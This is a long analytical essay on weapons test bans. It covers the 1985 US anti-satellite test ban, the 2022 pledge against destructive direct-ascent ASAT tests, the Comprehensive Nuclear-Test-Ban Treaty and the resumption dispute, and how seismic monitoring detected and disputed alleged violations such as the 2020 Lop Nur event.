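The American sensor got further, because Congress stopped the tests only after the first hit. The Air Force had planned at least a dozen interceptions over about three years. Twelve hits in twelve tests would have shown, at 95 percent confidence, that the missile was at least 78 percent reliable, whereas one hit in one test shows only that it was at least 5 percent reliable. The ban left the Air Force unable to find out how often the sensor would work.

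Development of the sensor continued, however. In 1986 the Air Force flew two more missiles with the warhead aimed at a star. The star's heat gave the sensor something to find and follow, but the flights could not test whether the warhead would hit a target. The US Army was also testing a very similar homing vehicle for missile defence. The vehicle failed its first two tests in 1983, but in June 1984 it hit a dummy warhead in space. The pause kept the Air Force from proving that its weapon worked, but other programmes continued to improve the technology the weapon needed.

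### Why the American programme ended

The Reagan administration cancelled the F-15 missile in 1988. The test ban had added to older problems with cost and schedule. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the estimated cost rose from about $500 million in the early 1970s to $1.5 billion in 1982 and more than $3.6 billion in 1983. The 1983 estimate was about $32 million for each of the 112 missiles the Air Force planned to deploy, not counting the F-15s or the network that tracked the targets. The schedule had slipped by several years before Congress restricted any tests.

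The missile was also becoming less useful. The Federation estimated that the missile could reach 26 of the 92 Soviet satellites in orbit in 1983 but only 10 of the 67 expected in 1989, because the Soviet Union was moving satellites to higher orbits. The Air Force did not much like the missile because it would have been very expensive, according to *Sword and shield*, Day's article about a 1983 CIA report on how the Soviet Union might protect its satellites from the weapon.

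But the White House kept supporting the missile long after these problems were known. In 1986 Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the test ban. In May 1987 he published a white paper on the programme, which Fitzwater (1987) summarised for reporters in *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*. In the white paper, the administration blamed Congress for setbacks in testing and deployment over the previous two years and asked for relief from the ban.

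The ban was probably decisive because the programme was already weak. Delay usually raises the cost of a weapon, and the Air Force could not resolve doubts about the sensor without more test interceptions. A cheaper missile with strong support in the Air Force might have survived a few years without tests. However, the effects of the ban and of funding decisions are hard to separate, because Congress controlled both, and members who doubted that the weapon was worth its price had reason to vote against both funding and testing.

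### The Soviet advantage

The administration's main objection was that the ban let the Soviet Union keep the world's only operational ASAT. That much was true, as the Soviet Union had completed 20 tests before the pause and did not have to give up the interceptor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American satellites had detected Soviet crews keeping several launch pads highly ready, for example by clearing snow promptly.

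Although the Soviet interceptor was called operational, it gave the Soviet Union only a limited advantage. The Federation estimated that the Soviet Union could attack about one satellite a day and would need several weeks to attack the 18 American satellites in low orbits. Early-warning satellites and most communications satellites were far beyond the interceptor's reach. The Federation opposed the American missile, so it had reason to play down the Soviet threat, but General Allen had no such reason and had also doubted the interceptor.

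An indefinite pause would also have weakened the Soviet interceptor over time. Durch (1984), in *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Arms Control Options, and the Military Use of Space*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, noted that a test ban would rely on long disuse to degrade the weapon. He thought the existing interceptor gave the United States little reason to seek limits, and that a better reason was to prevent more capable weapons on both sides.

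The administration also said it needed an American ASAT to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. Durch thought this might work if neither side depended heavily on satellites in war. If NATO came to depend on them more than the Soviet Union did, a threat to retaliate in kind would probably deter very little.

Some Soviet work on space weapons continued during the pause. Day describes Polyus-Skif, a satellite meant to carry a laser to attack satellites in Reagan's missile defence system. A test version failed to reach orbit in May 1987. The project was probably a response more to the American missile defence plan than to the pause in interceptor tests, so it is weak evidence that the pause redirected effort.

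### The pledge of April 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a ground-launched missile. The collision made at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing", a pledge no other country had made.

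*U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) lists the times countries have destroyed satellites with missiles: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The 2008 American shot hit a failed intelligence satellite.

That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to adopt Resolution 77/41, a nonbinding call for all states to make the same commitment. Canada had joined the pledge in May, and the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) records that New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October. All 27 members of the European Union later made the commitment, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*.

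The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counted 37 countries besides the United States that had pledged not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests as of January 2025. The Lowy Institute put the number at about three dozen in October 2026, so the pledge seems to have gained few supporters in between.

Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, have not joined the pause. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and they cite Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile defence that includes interceptors in space, as the kind of threat it should stop. In November 2026 Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization repeated their promise not to be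 the first to put weapons in space, as reported in Sputnik's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026). Russia could still fire another missile at a satellite from the ground without breaking that promise.

The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it would give up little that it values. The American pledge fits this description. *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (Panda and Silverstein, 2022) notes that the pledge largely formalized what the United States had been doing since 2008, and that the country had not declared plans since the Cold War to deploy a missile designed to destroy satellites. American support for the pledge may also be fading. The pledge was not among the seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that an American delegate gave a UN working group in July 2026.

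### What the pledge permits

The words "destructive" and "direct-ascent" both narrow the pledge.

| Activity | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite in a test with a missile from the ground, a ship or an aircraft | Yes |
| Firing such a missile so that it passes close to a satellite | No |
| Firing it at an empty point in space | No |
| Testing an orbital interceptor, even destructively | No |
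| Destroying a ballistic missile in a missile-defence trial | No |
| Building direct-ascent weapons, or using them in war | No |

Engineers can learn a good deal from firing a missile close to a satellite without hitting it. In the first anti-satellite test by any country, in 1959, an American missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of a satellite. A modern missile could fly much closer, and its sensor could track the satellite for most of the approach. Engineers can also fire at a calculated point where an imaginary satellite would be. Russia tested its missile without hitting anything before using it to destroy a satellite in 2021.

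The gap is larger for orbital interceptors. Kimball cites a Secure World Foundation count of 16 destructive ASAT tests since 1968. Five used missiles, and most of the other eleven were presumably tests of the Soviet orbital interceptor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) classes the F-15 missile as a direct-ascent weapon. If both superpowers had made the 2022 pledge in 1983, it would have stopped the American test of that missile in 1985 but let the Soviet Union keep testing its interceptor.

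Countries are developing orbital weapons again. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). China tested one the following month, when a satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). People quoted in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) said the test left no dangerous debris field. China has not made the pledge, but the test would not have broken it, because the weapon was already in orbit and the target was not a satellite.

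### Missile-defence trials as a substitute

Missile-defence trials are the most useful substitute for ASAT tests. An interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles in space needs the same kinds of rocket, guidance and homing warhead as a direct-ascent ASAT. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a satellite can be the easier target. It follows a predictable path and usually can't manoeuvre much, whereas a missile may arrive without warning and release decoys.

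The interceptor must also be able to reach the satellite's altitude. A missile can typically lift a payload straight up to about half its maximum range. If the Earth were flat and had no air, a missile launched at speed *v* would travel furthest when fired at 45 degrees, with a range of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Fired straight up, it would reach a height of *v*²/2*g*, which is half that range. By this rule, an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres.

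In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a satellite with a modified Standard Missile-3, an interceptor designed for missile defence, which showed that missile-defence tests can substitute for anti-satellite tests. In 1983 the Federation of American Scientists could reasonably argue that only tests against objects in space would prove that an anti-satellite weapon's sensor worked. A country that regularly hits ballistic missiles above the atmosphere now gets much of that proof from those intercepts. It still needs to track the satellite accurately and perhaps make some changes to the interceptor's software.

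In 1984, Durch warned that non-nuclear missile-defence interceptors could give each superpower a minimum ASAT capability that no ASAT treaty would remove, although limits on testing any weapon against objects in space could reduce it. For many years the United States resisted binding ASAT limits partly because they might restrict its missile defences.

### Slower weapons or less debris

The pledge does far more to prevent debris than to slow weapons development. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. India's 2019 test made hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece was still in orbit three years later. Missile-defence trials leave little debris in orbit because their targets travel too slowly to stay there.

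No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. The pledge not to conduct such tests may have helped by making them more embarrassing, but the record is too short to tell. Eleven years passed between the American satellite shootdown in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, before the pledge existed.

The restriction would most affect a country with no missile defences and no earlier ASAT test, because it would have to rely on a weapon that had never hit a target. Few such countries were trying to build one. Other considerations probably matter more to countries that already have these missiles. An attack with one is easy to trace and creates debris that endangers the attacker's own satellites. Destroying one satellite also achieves less when it belongs to a network of hundreds. Jamming and cyberattacks are harder to trace and create no debris, and the pledge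 does not restrict them.

The American ban of 1985 had a better chance of slowing a weapon because it covered every ASAT test against an object in space, whether or not it left debris. It also came when the missile had hit only one target and the Air Force had few other ways to show that it worked. A pause today would have to cover orbital interceptors and at least some missile-defence trials to have the same effect. The United States is unlikely to accept that while it is developing interceptors for Golden Dome, and China's October test suggests that China would also have something to lose.

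## The complete ban on nuclear test explosions

The treaties of 1963 and 1974 limited where the nuclear powers could test and how large a test could be. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions. Many supporters see it as a freeze on warhead design, because a country that cannot test has little reason to trust a weapon far beyond what it has already tested. The treaty has never entered into force, but the five countries that have tested most say they are observing moratoria.

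### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, each party promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The promise covers explosions for mining or excavation as well as weapon tests, and it has no expiry date. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (Garwin, 1997) explains that the negotiators meant to allow no nuclear yield at all, not even the equivalent of a milligram of explosive. Garwin, a physicist, helped design the first American hydrogen bomb.

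The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration told the Senate that a definition was unnecessary and would cause problems, and instead gave examples of what the treaty allowed, such as running a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, the main negotiating countries all take the ban to cover any experiment that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start such a reaction, are legal. This reading would bar Los Alamos from repeating the more energetic of the hydronuclear experiments that Eisenhower approved during the 1958 to 1961 testing pause.

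Most other weapons work remains legal. A party may keep its warheads, build more of them and design new ones. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) notes that the treaty also does not restrict computer simulation, new missiles or better systems for commanding nuclear forces.

### Why the treaty is not in force

After protests in Kazakhstan, the Soviet government agreed to close its main test site there, and in October 1991 it announced a one-year pause in testing. The US Congress imposed a moratorium the following year over President George H. W. Bush's objections, and President Clinton extended it. India opposed the draft treaty in the negotiating conference, which worked by consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports 188 signatories.

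The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. They all took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Nine still need to ratify: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Until all nine ratify, no party can demand an inspection of a suspected test site.

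Countries that have signed must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five main nuclear powers stated jointly that a test explosion would do so. But a signatory can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, and told the UN in 2025 that it was "not currently pursuing" it. The word "currently" leaves open whether the United States has ended its duty, though a government that wanted to test could easily do so by stating that it will not become a party.

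### What designers learned from test explosions

Garwin lists the main purposes of test explosions. Designers used them to develop new models, check that the factory version worked and find out whether a new idea was feasible. They also tested weapons in marginal conditions, such as extreme cold, and checked that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. Other explosions provided physics data or showed how a nuclear blast affects equipment. Routine maintenance was seldom a reason to test, even when testing was legal.

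The United States typically used about six explosions to develop a new model, and France reportedly used about 22. By the rule used earlier for missiles, six successes in six tests show with 95 percent confidence only that a weapon is at least 61 percent reliable. Designers therefore cannot have become confident in a weapon just by counting successes. They used each explosion to check their calculations, and they tested parts such as detonators separately, as often as they liked.

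Garwin thought the nuclear powers could keep their existing weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades without explosions. If a warhead worked when it was new, technicians need to check that it has not changed and rebuild it if it has. Each year the American programme took apart 11 warheads of every type. If all 11 are sound, a fault could still affect up to 24 percent of that type, at 95 percent confidence. After five years and 55 sound warheads, that limit falls to about 5 percent. Such inspections should find a common fault quickly but might miss a rare one for years.

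A complete ban prevents the completion of any new design that needs even one test explosion, but it does not delay designs that need none. How much the ban slows innovation therefore depends on which weapons need explosive tests.

### First bombs

The ban does little to stop a country from building a first, simple bomb. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested that design. Garwin thought a country could secretly build the simplest kind of weapon with reasonable confidence, and warned against assuming that newcomers must repeat every step the first nuclear powers took. Because the physics was by then widely known and computers widely available, he judged the remaining barriers to be more legal and political than technical, although controls on nuclear material were still extremely important. Israel and Pakistan were believed to have weapons, or parts ready to assemble,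 though neither had openly tested one.

At this stage, a test mainly shows other countries that the bomb exists, as India's first explosion did in 1974. A country that observes the ban may have a weapon but cannot demonstrate it, which probably makes the weapon less useful as a threat.

At the end of 1997, Garwin thought the UN vote had made it harder for such countries to test. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. India and Pakistan declared moratoria after their 1998 tests and have kept to them, so international opposition may have helped keep their test series short even though it did not prevent the tests.

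### New advanced designs

The ban is a much bigger obstacle to a compact hydrogen warhead for a long-range missile. Garwin concluded that no country could have much confidence in a new, untested hydrogen weapon. An experienced nuclear power could build new weapons similar to those it had tested, but would not fully trust them. It could not develop anything radically new, such as the X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that American scientists worked on in the 1980s.

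A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the Arms Control Association quotes, similarly found that even the five main nuclear powers probably could not deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several explosions of more than a kiloton each.

North Korea's behaviour fits this view. If it had wanted only a simple bomb, it could have stopped after its first few tests, but it continued until 2017, when it tested what it called a hydrogen bomb. It may also have tested to impress its enemies, so the tests do not prove that its designers needed them.

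The United States has not put an entirely new warhead design into service since about 1990, and the test ban is only part of the reason. President Bush stopped production of the newest submarine warhead in January 1992, eight months before the last American test, because the Cold War was over. In the mid-2000s the weapons laboratories worked on a replacement warhead that they expected to approve without a test, but Congress stopped funding it at the end of 2007.

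Better evidence comes from the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, which officials plan to base on designs that the United States tested before 1992 so that it will not need a test explosion. A shortage of money or enemies would not by itself keep designers so close to old designs. The freeze does not rule out new weapons, however. If the navy accepts the W93, the United States will have a new weapon within its old range of experience, as Garwin thought possible, and will have more confidence in it than he expected.

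The evidence from Russia and China is harder to interpret. Shortly before the dispute over testing in late 2025, Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon. Both are new delivery systems, which the treaty does not restrict. President Putin had presented them in 2018 as answers to American missile defences, so they are weak evidence that the test ban redirected Russian effort. China is rapidly building more missiles and warheads, but satellite images of new silos cannot show whether the warheads inside are new designs.

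### Improvements to existing weapons

In the treaty's preamble, the parties say that ending tests will constrain the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. The constraint applies mainly to the nuclear parts. The United States has rebuilt several of its warheads since 1996, including the W76 submarine warhead, and by early 2020 it had deployed a version of the W76 with a much lower yield. At the end of 2024 it finished producing the B61-12, a rebuilt bomb whose guided tail makes it more accurate. It did all this without a test explosion.

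Accuracy can matter more than yield against a hardened target, such as a missile silo, because the distance at which an explosion destroys the target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A bomb that lands twice as close therefore needs only about an eighth of the yield to destroy the same target. The test ban, like the new-type rule in SALT II, does not restrict guidance, so a country can make an old warhead considerably more dangerous without changing its nuclear parts.

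Garwin expected the nuclear powers to do little more than maintain their existing weapon types, because they would put reliability first. That has largely been true of the nuclear parts of American warheads, but much less true of complete weapons.

### Unequal test records

The countries that stopped testing had very different amounts of data. The test counts below come from the Arms Control Association.

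| Country | Tests | Last test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1990 | Signed, ratification withdrawn |
| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

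The United States has tested about 23 times as often as China. China's 45 tests are enough for seven models at six explosions per model, or two at the French rate. These estimates are rough, because many tests had other purposes and designers learned more from some than from others. Britain has also conducted 45 tests, but it held 24 of them jointly with the United States, a far more experienced partner.

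A test ban preserves existing differences in how much test data countries have. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most data, had stopped testing by the end of 1992, while France and China kept testing until 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature. Like the superpowers in 1958, France and China had good reason to finish their work before a ban.

Supporters of the ban argue that the United States would therefore lose by ending it. Rusten (2026) argues in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the United States and Russia have the most to lose if others resume testing, and that China would gain much more than either. The Stimson Center thinks North Korea would probably gain too. The argument is plausible, because designers in a country conducting its fiftieth test probably learn more than those in a country conducting its thousandth.

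These organisations all want to keep the ban, but some officials with less reason to defend it agree with them. Brandon Williams, President Trump's choice to run the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, told the Senate in 2025 that the United States had collected more test data than any other country and that he would not advise testing.

The United States would also be slow to resume testing. The Arms Control Association estimates that a simple demonstration explosion would take at least 18 months to prepare. A larger test with instruments to collect useful data could take three years or more and cost several hundred million dollars. If Washington announced its plans in advance, a rival with a better-prepared site could test first, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

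Rusten nevertheless thinks China is extremely unlikely to be the first to break the moratorium while the United States and Russia observe it. If she is right, the Chinese government must value something more than the data, perhaps its reputation or the absence of new American tests.

### The case against the ban

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval required 67 votes. According to the Arms Control Association, the debate centred on the American programme to maintain warheads without test explosions and the international network for detecting tests, both of which were then unproven.

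Six former defence secretaries urged the Senate to vote against the treaty, partly because they expected confidence in American warheads to decline over the decades. Garwin's own forecast gives this objection some force, because he promised only "at least several decades" and the last American test was 34 years ago. Each replacement part can also make a warhead slightly different from the one designers tested.

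So far the record favours the treaty's supporters. Rusten reports that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no technical or military need for explosive tests. The secretaries rely on the experts who run the maintenance programme, and those experts have had no test explosions to check their judgement against. But opponents of the treaty have held office for much of that time and have also signed the certifications. The programme has worked for 30 years, but it may not work for another 30.

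A permanent ban could also prevent a government from fixing an unexpected problem, like the safety fault that held up one Los Alamos weapon during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. Designers now know far more, so such a problem is less likely but still possible. A government might also want a different kind of weapon from those it tested in the Cold War, and the ban would prevent it from testing one. Supporters of a freeze regard that restriction as the point of the treaty, so they disagree with opponents about whether new weapons are desirable.

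Opponents also object that the ban may not bind everyone equally. If one country secretly carries out very small explosions while another does not, only the country that complies gives up what such tests teach. The United States accused Russia of this in 2019, and in February 2026 it said that China had held a secret test in June 2020. Russia and China deny the charges, and the evidence is disputed. The Arms Control Association replies that very small explosions would be of little use to advanced nuclear powers. That makes cheating less dangerous, but it does not answer the complaint about unfairness.

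In May 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed whether a quick nuclear test could also be used to put pressure on Russia and China in arms talks. Such a test would serve mainly as a signal, and Russia or China could respond with a test of its own.

### The dispute over resuming tests

At the end of October 2025, just before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this was hard to interpret because the Department of Energy tests warheads while the military tests missiles, so Trump could have meant either explosions or launches. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump had told an interviewer that the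 United States would test because Russia and China did.

Putin then ordered options for resuming Russian tests, though his spokesman said that Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. China said it would also keep its moratorium. At the UN that autumn, the United States voted for the first time against the annual resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to vote against the resolution, which Russia and China supported.

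New START, the last treaty capping the number of American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Stimson Center describes the testing moratorium as the one meaningful restraint that remains, and as a limit on the quality of weapons rather than their quantity, which New START had limited. However, a freeze on designs without a cap on numbers leaves governments free to build more of the weapons they already trust, which is how Huntington expected them to respond to limits on quality. *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* (Lemon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Russian deputy defence minister named new facilities for nuclear forces among his country's top construction priorities.

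It is unclear how close the United States is to testing. On 10 September 2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said that the administration had taken no active steps towards a test explosion that year, but that he believed it was still exploring its options. Two weeks later, the Russian foreign ministry said it was alarmed by American statements about starting test preparations, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

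Legal experiments can add to the suspicion. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Russia had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States had been pressing China to agree to such visits.

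In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, told a newspaper that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that Russia did not want to resume testing but would respond if the United States or any other country tested. Trump's demand for testing "on an equal basis" follows similar reasoning, but he believes other countries have already started. If governments will stop testing only while they believe their rivals have stopped, a mistaken report of a secret explosion could end the moratorium as easily as a real explosion.

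## Detecting forbidden tests

Large nuclear tests are among the easiest military activities to detect from abroad. A mistaken accusation is most likely when the suspected test is small, because the weak signal from a small nuclear explosion can resemble that of an earthquake or a mine blast.

Weapon designs are much harder to observe than full-scale tests, because engineers can keep drawings, calculations and parts indoors. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that a country can assemble a nuclear weapon in small laboratories or scattered buildings. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the plants that make uranium and plutonium for weapons, which are large or release detectable traces. Other countries can also detect a full-scale test, because it sends energy through rock, air or space. This method fails when a test is very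 small, or when engineers replace it with a laboratory experiment or a calculation.

### How the global network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a monitoring network, although its treaty is not in force. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

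Seismometers matter most for underground tests. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how events are found. Software at each station compares the signal's strength over the last few moments with its average over a longer period, and flags the possible arrival of a seismic wave when the ratio passes a threshold. Computers then look for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations, and analysts review the result. Many stations use a group of sensors instead of one. Adding *n* recordings together improves the signal relative to random noise by up to √*n*, so 16 sensors are up to four times as sensitive as one.

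Analysts then have to work out what caused the event. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which travel like sound. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Analysts can also compare a new recording with old ones from the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) did this for a magnitude 4.8 event near the Chinese nuclear test site and found that it looked more like earlier earthquakes than like past nuclear tests.

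The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six North Korean tests. In some places it can detect smaller explosions by searching for signals with the same shape as a recording of an earlier event nearby. Kitov estimates the improvement at about a factor of ten. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, quotes a 2020 report by Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, which says that recordings of past explosions at known test sites may let the network detect new explosions there with yields of only a few tons. But detecting a signal that small does not establish what caused it.

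### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether some Soviet tests exceeded the limit.

Analysts estimated a test's yield from its seismic magnitude with a formula of this form:

magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + correction for the site

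*A* and *B* had come mainly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet sites transmits waves better, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there, and the Nevada formula overestimates its size. The United States had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. When it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons. With an error that large, a 40-kiloton explosion would appear to be at the treaty limit.

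van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace how this error became an accusation. In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific reviewers agreed the next year that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Some legal tests therefore continued to look too large, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

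The treaty would have addressed this problem by requiring each country, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area. Analysts could then have fitted the formula to Soviet rock. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted that the country could measure the yields of Soviet tests. As a result, the data that might have resolved this doubt did not arrive until 1988.

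Officials also told Congress that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. This made cheating sound safer than it was. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both measuring 150 or below was less than 1 in 1,600. Analysts could also reduce the uncertainty by combining different kinds of seismic wave. With *Z* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5.

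Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group that wanted a complete test ban, so he was not neutral. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached the same conclusion about Soviet compliance. It reported in 1988 that statistical studies had found Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, in a passage quoted in testimony that FAS reproduces.

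### The joint experiments of 1988

The Natural Resources Defense Council helped break the deadlock. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits this private project with prompting the two governments to run their own experiments, in which each country's scientists visited the other's test site to measure an explosion.

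The Reagan administration wanted to use these experiments to demonstrate a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30 percent and more reliable than seismic estimates.

CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Distant Soviet seismometers measured 140, which the Soviet press agency TASS said was the planned yield. The American ambassador to the test talks said the explosion was clearly within the limit. He may well have been right, since a legal test of 140 kilotons could easily measure 160 with a 30 percent margin of error, but Washington had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

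The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests. The American government would not release these figures, but a Soviet journal published the yields of other tests in 1989. A Norwegian station had recorded four of those explosions, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30 percent. Seismometers outside the country could therefore measure yields about as accurately as a cable beside the bomb, at least for those four tests.

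In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September. The end of the Cold War must have made this easier, but the new data also helped by letting analysts replace assumptions about Soviet rock with measurements.

### The event near Lop Nur in 2020

American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

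Eleven days later, another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion.

The event was much smaller than earlier tests at Lop Nur. Ten tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard as this event did.

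CTBTO confirmed that at 9:18 GMT, the time Yeaw gave, its network detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold, and CTBTO said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. A *Science* passage reprinted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) explains that two jolts close together may come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the space it leaves, or from earthquakes. The coordinates CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a collapse at the site of the explosion, but location estimates for such weak signals can be far off, so the distance does not rule one out.

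NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the region. Liang quotes its conclusion that the signal's strong compressional waves can point to an explosion, but that earthquakes can look similar, particularly when only one good station recorded them. NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, noticed that the trace released by the United States contained an earlier signal from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one officials had highlighted. He had not yet published a conclusion.

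Other searches were also inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing to support or disprove the allegation. Kitov, who knew the date but not the time, searched three days of network data for a wide area of western China and found 30 small events, none of which was conclusive evidence of a test. Twenty occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. The alleged test falls within the same hours, but a test crew would presumably work in the daytime too.

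China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated the denial, according to WTOP.

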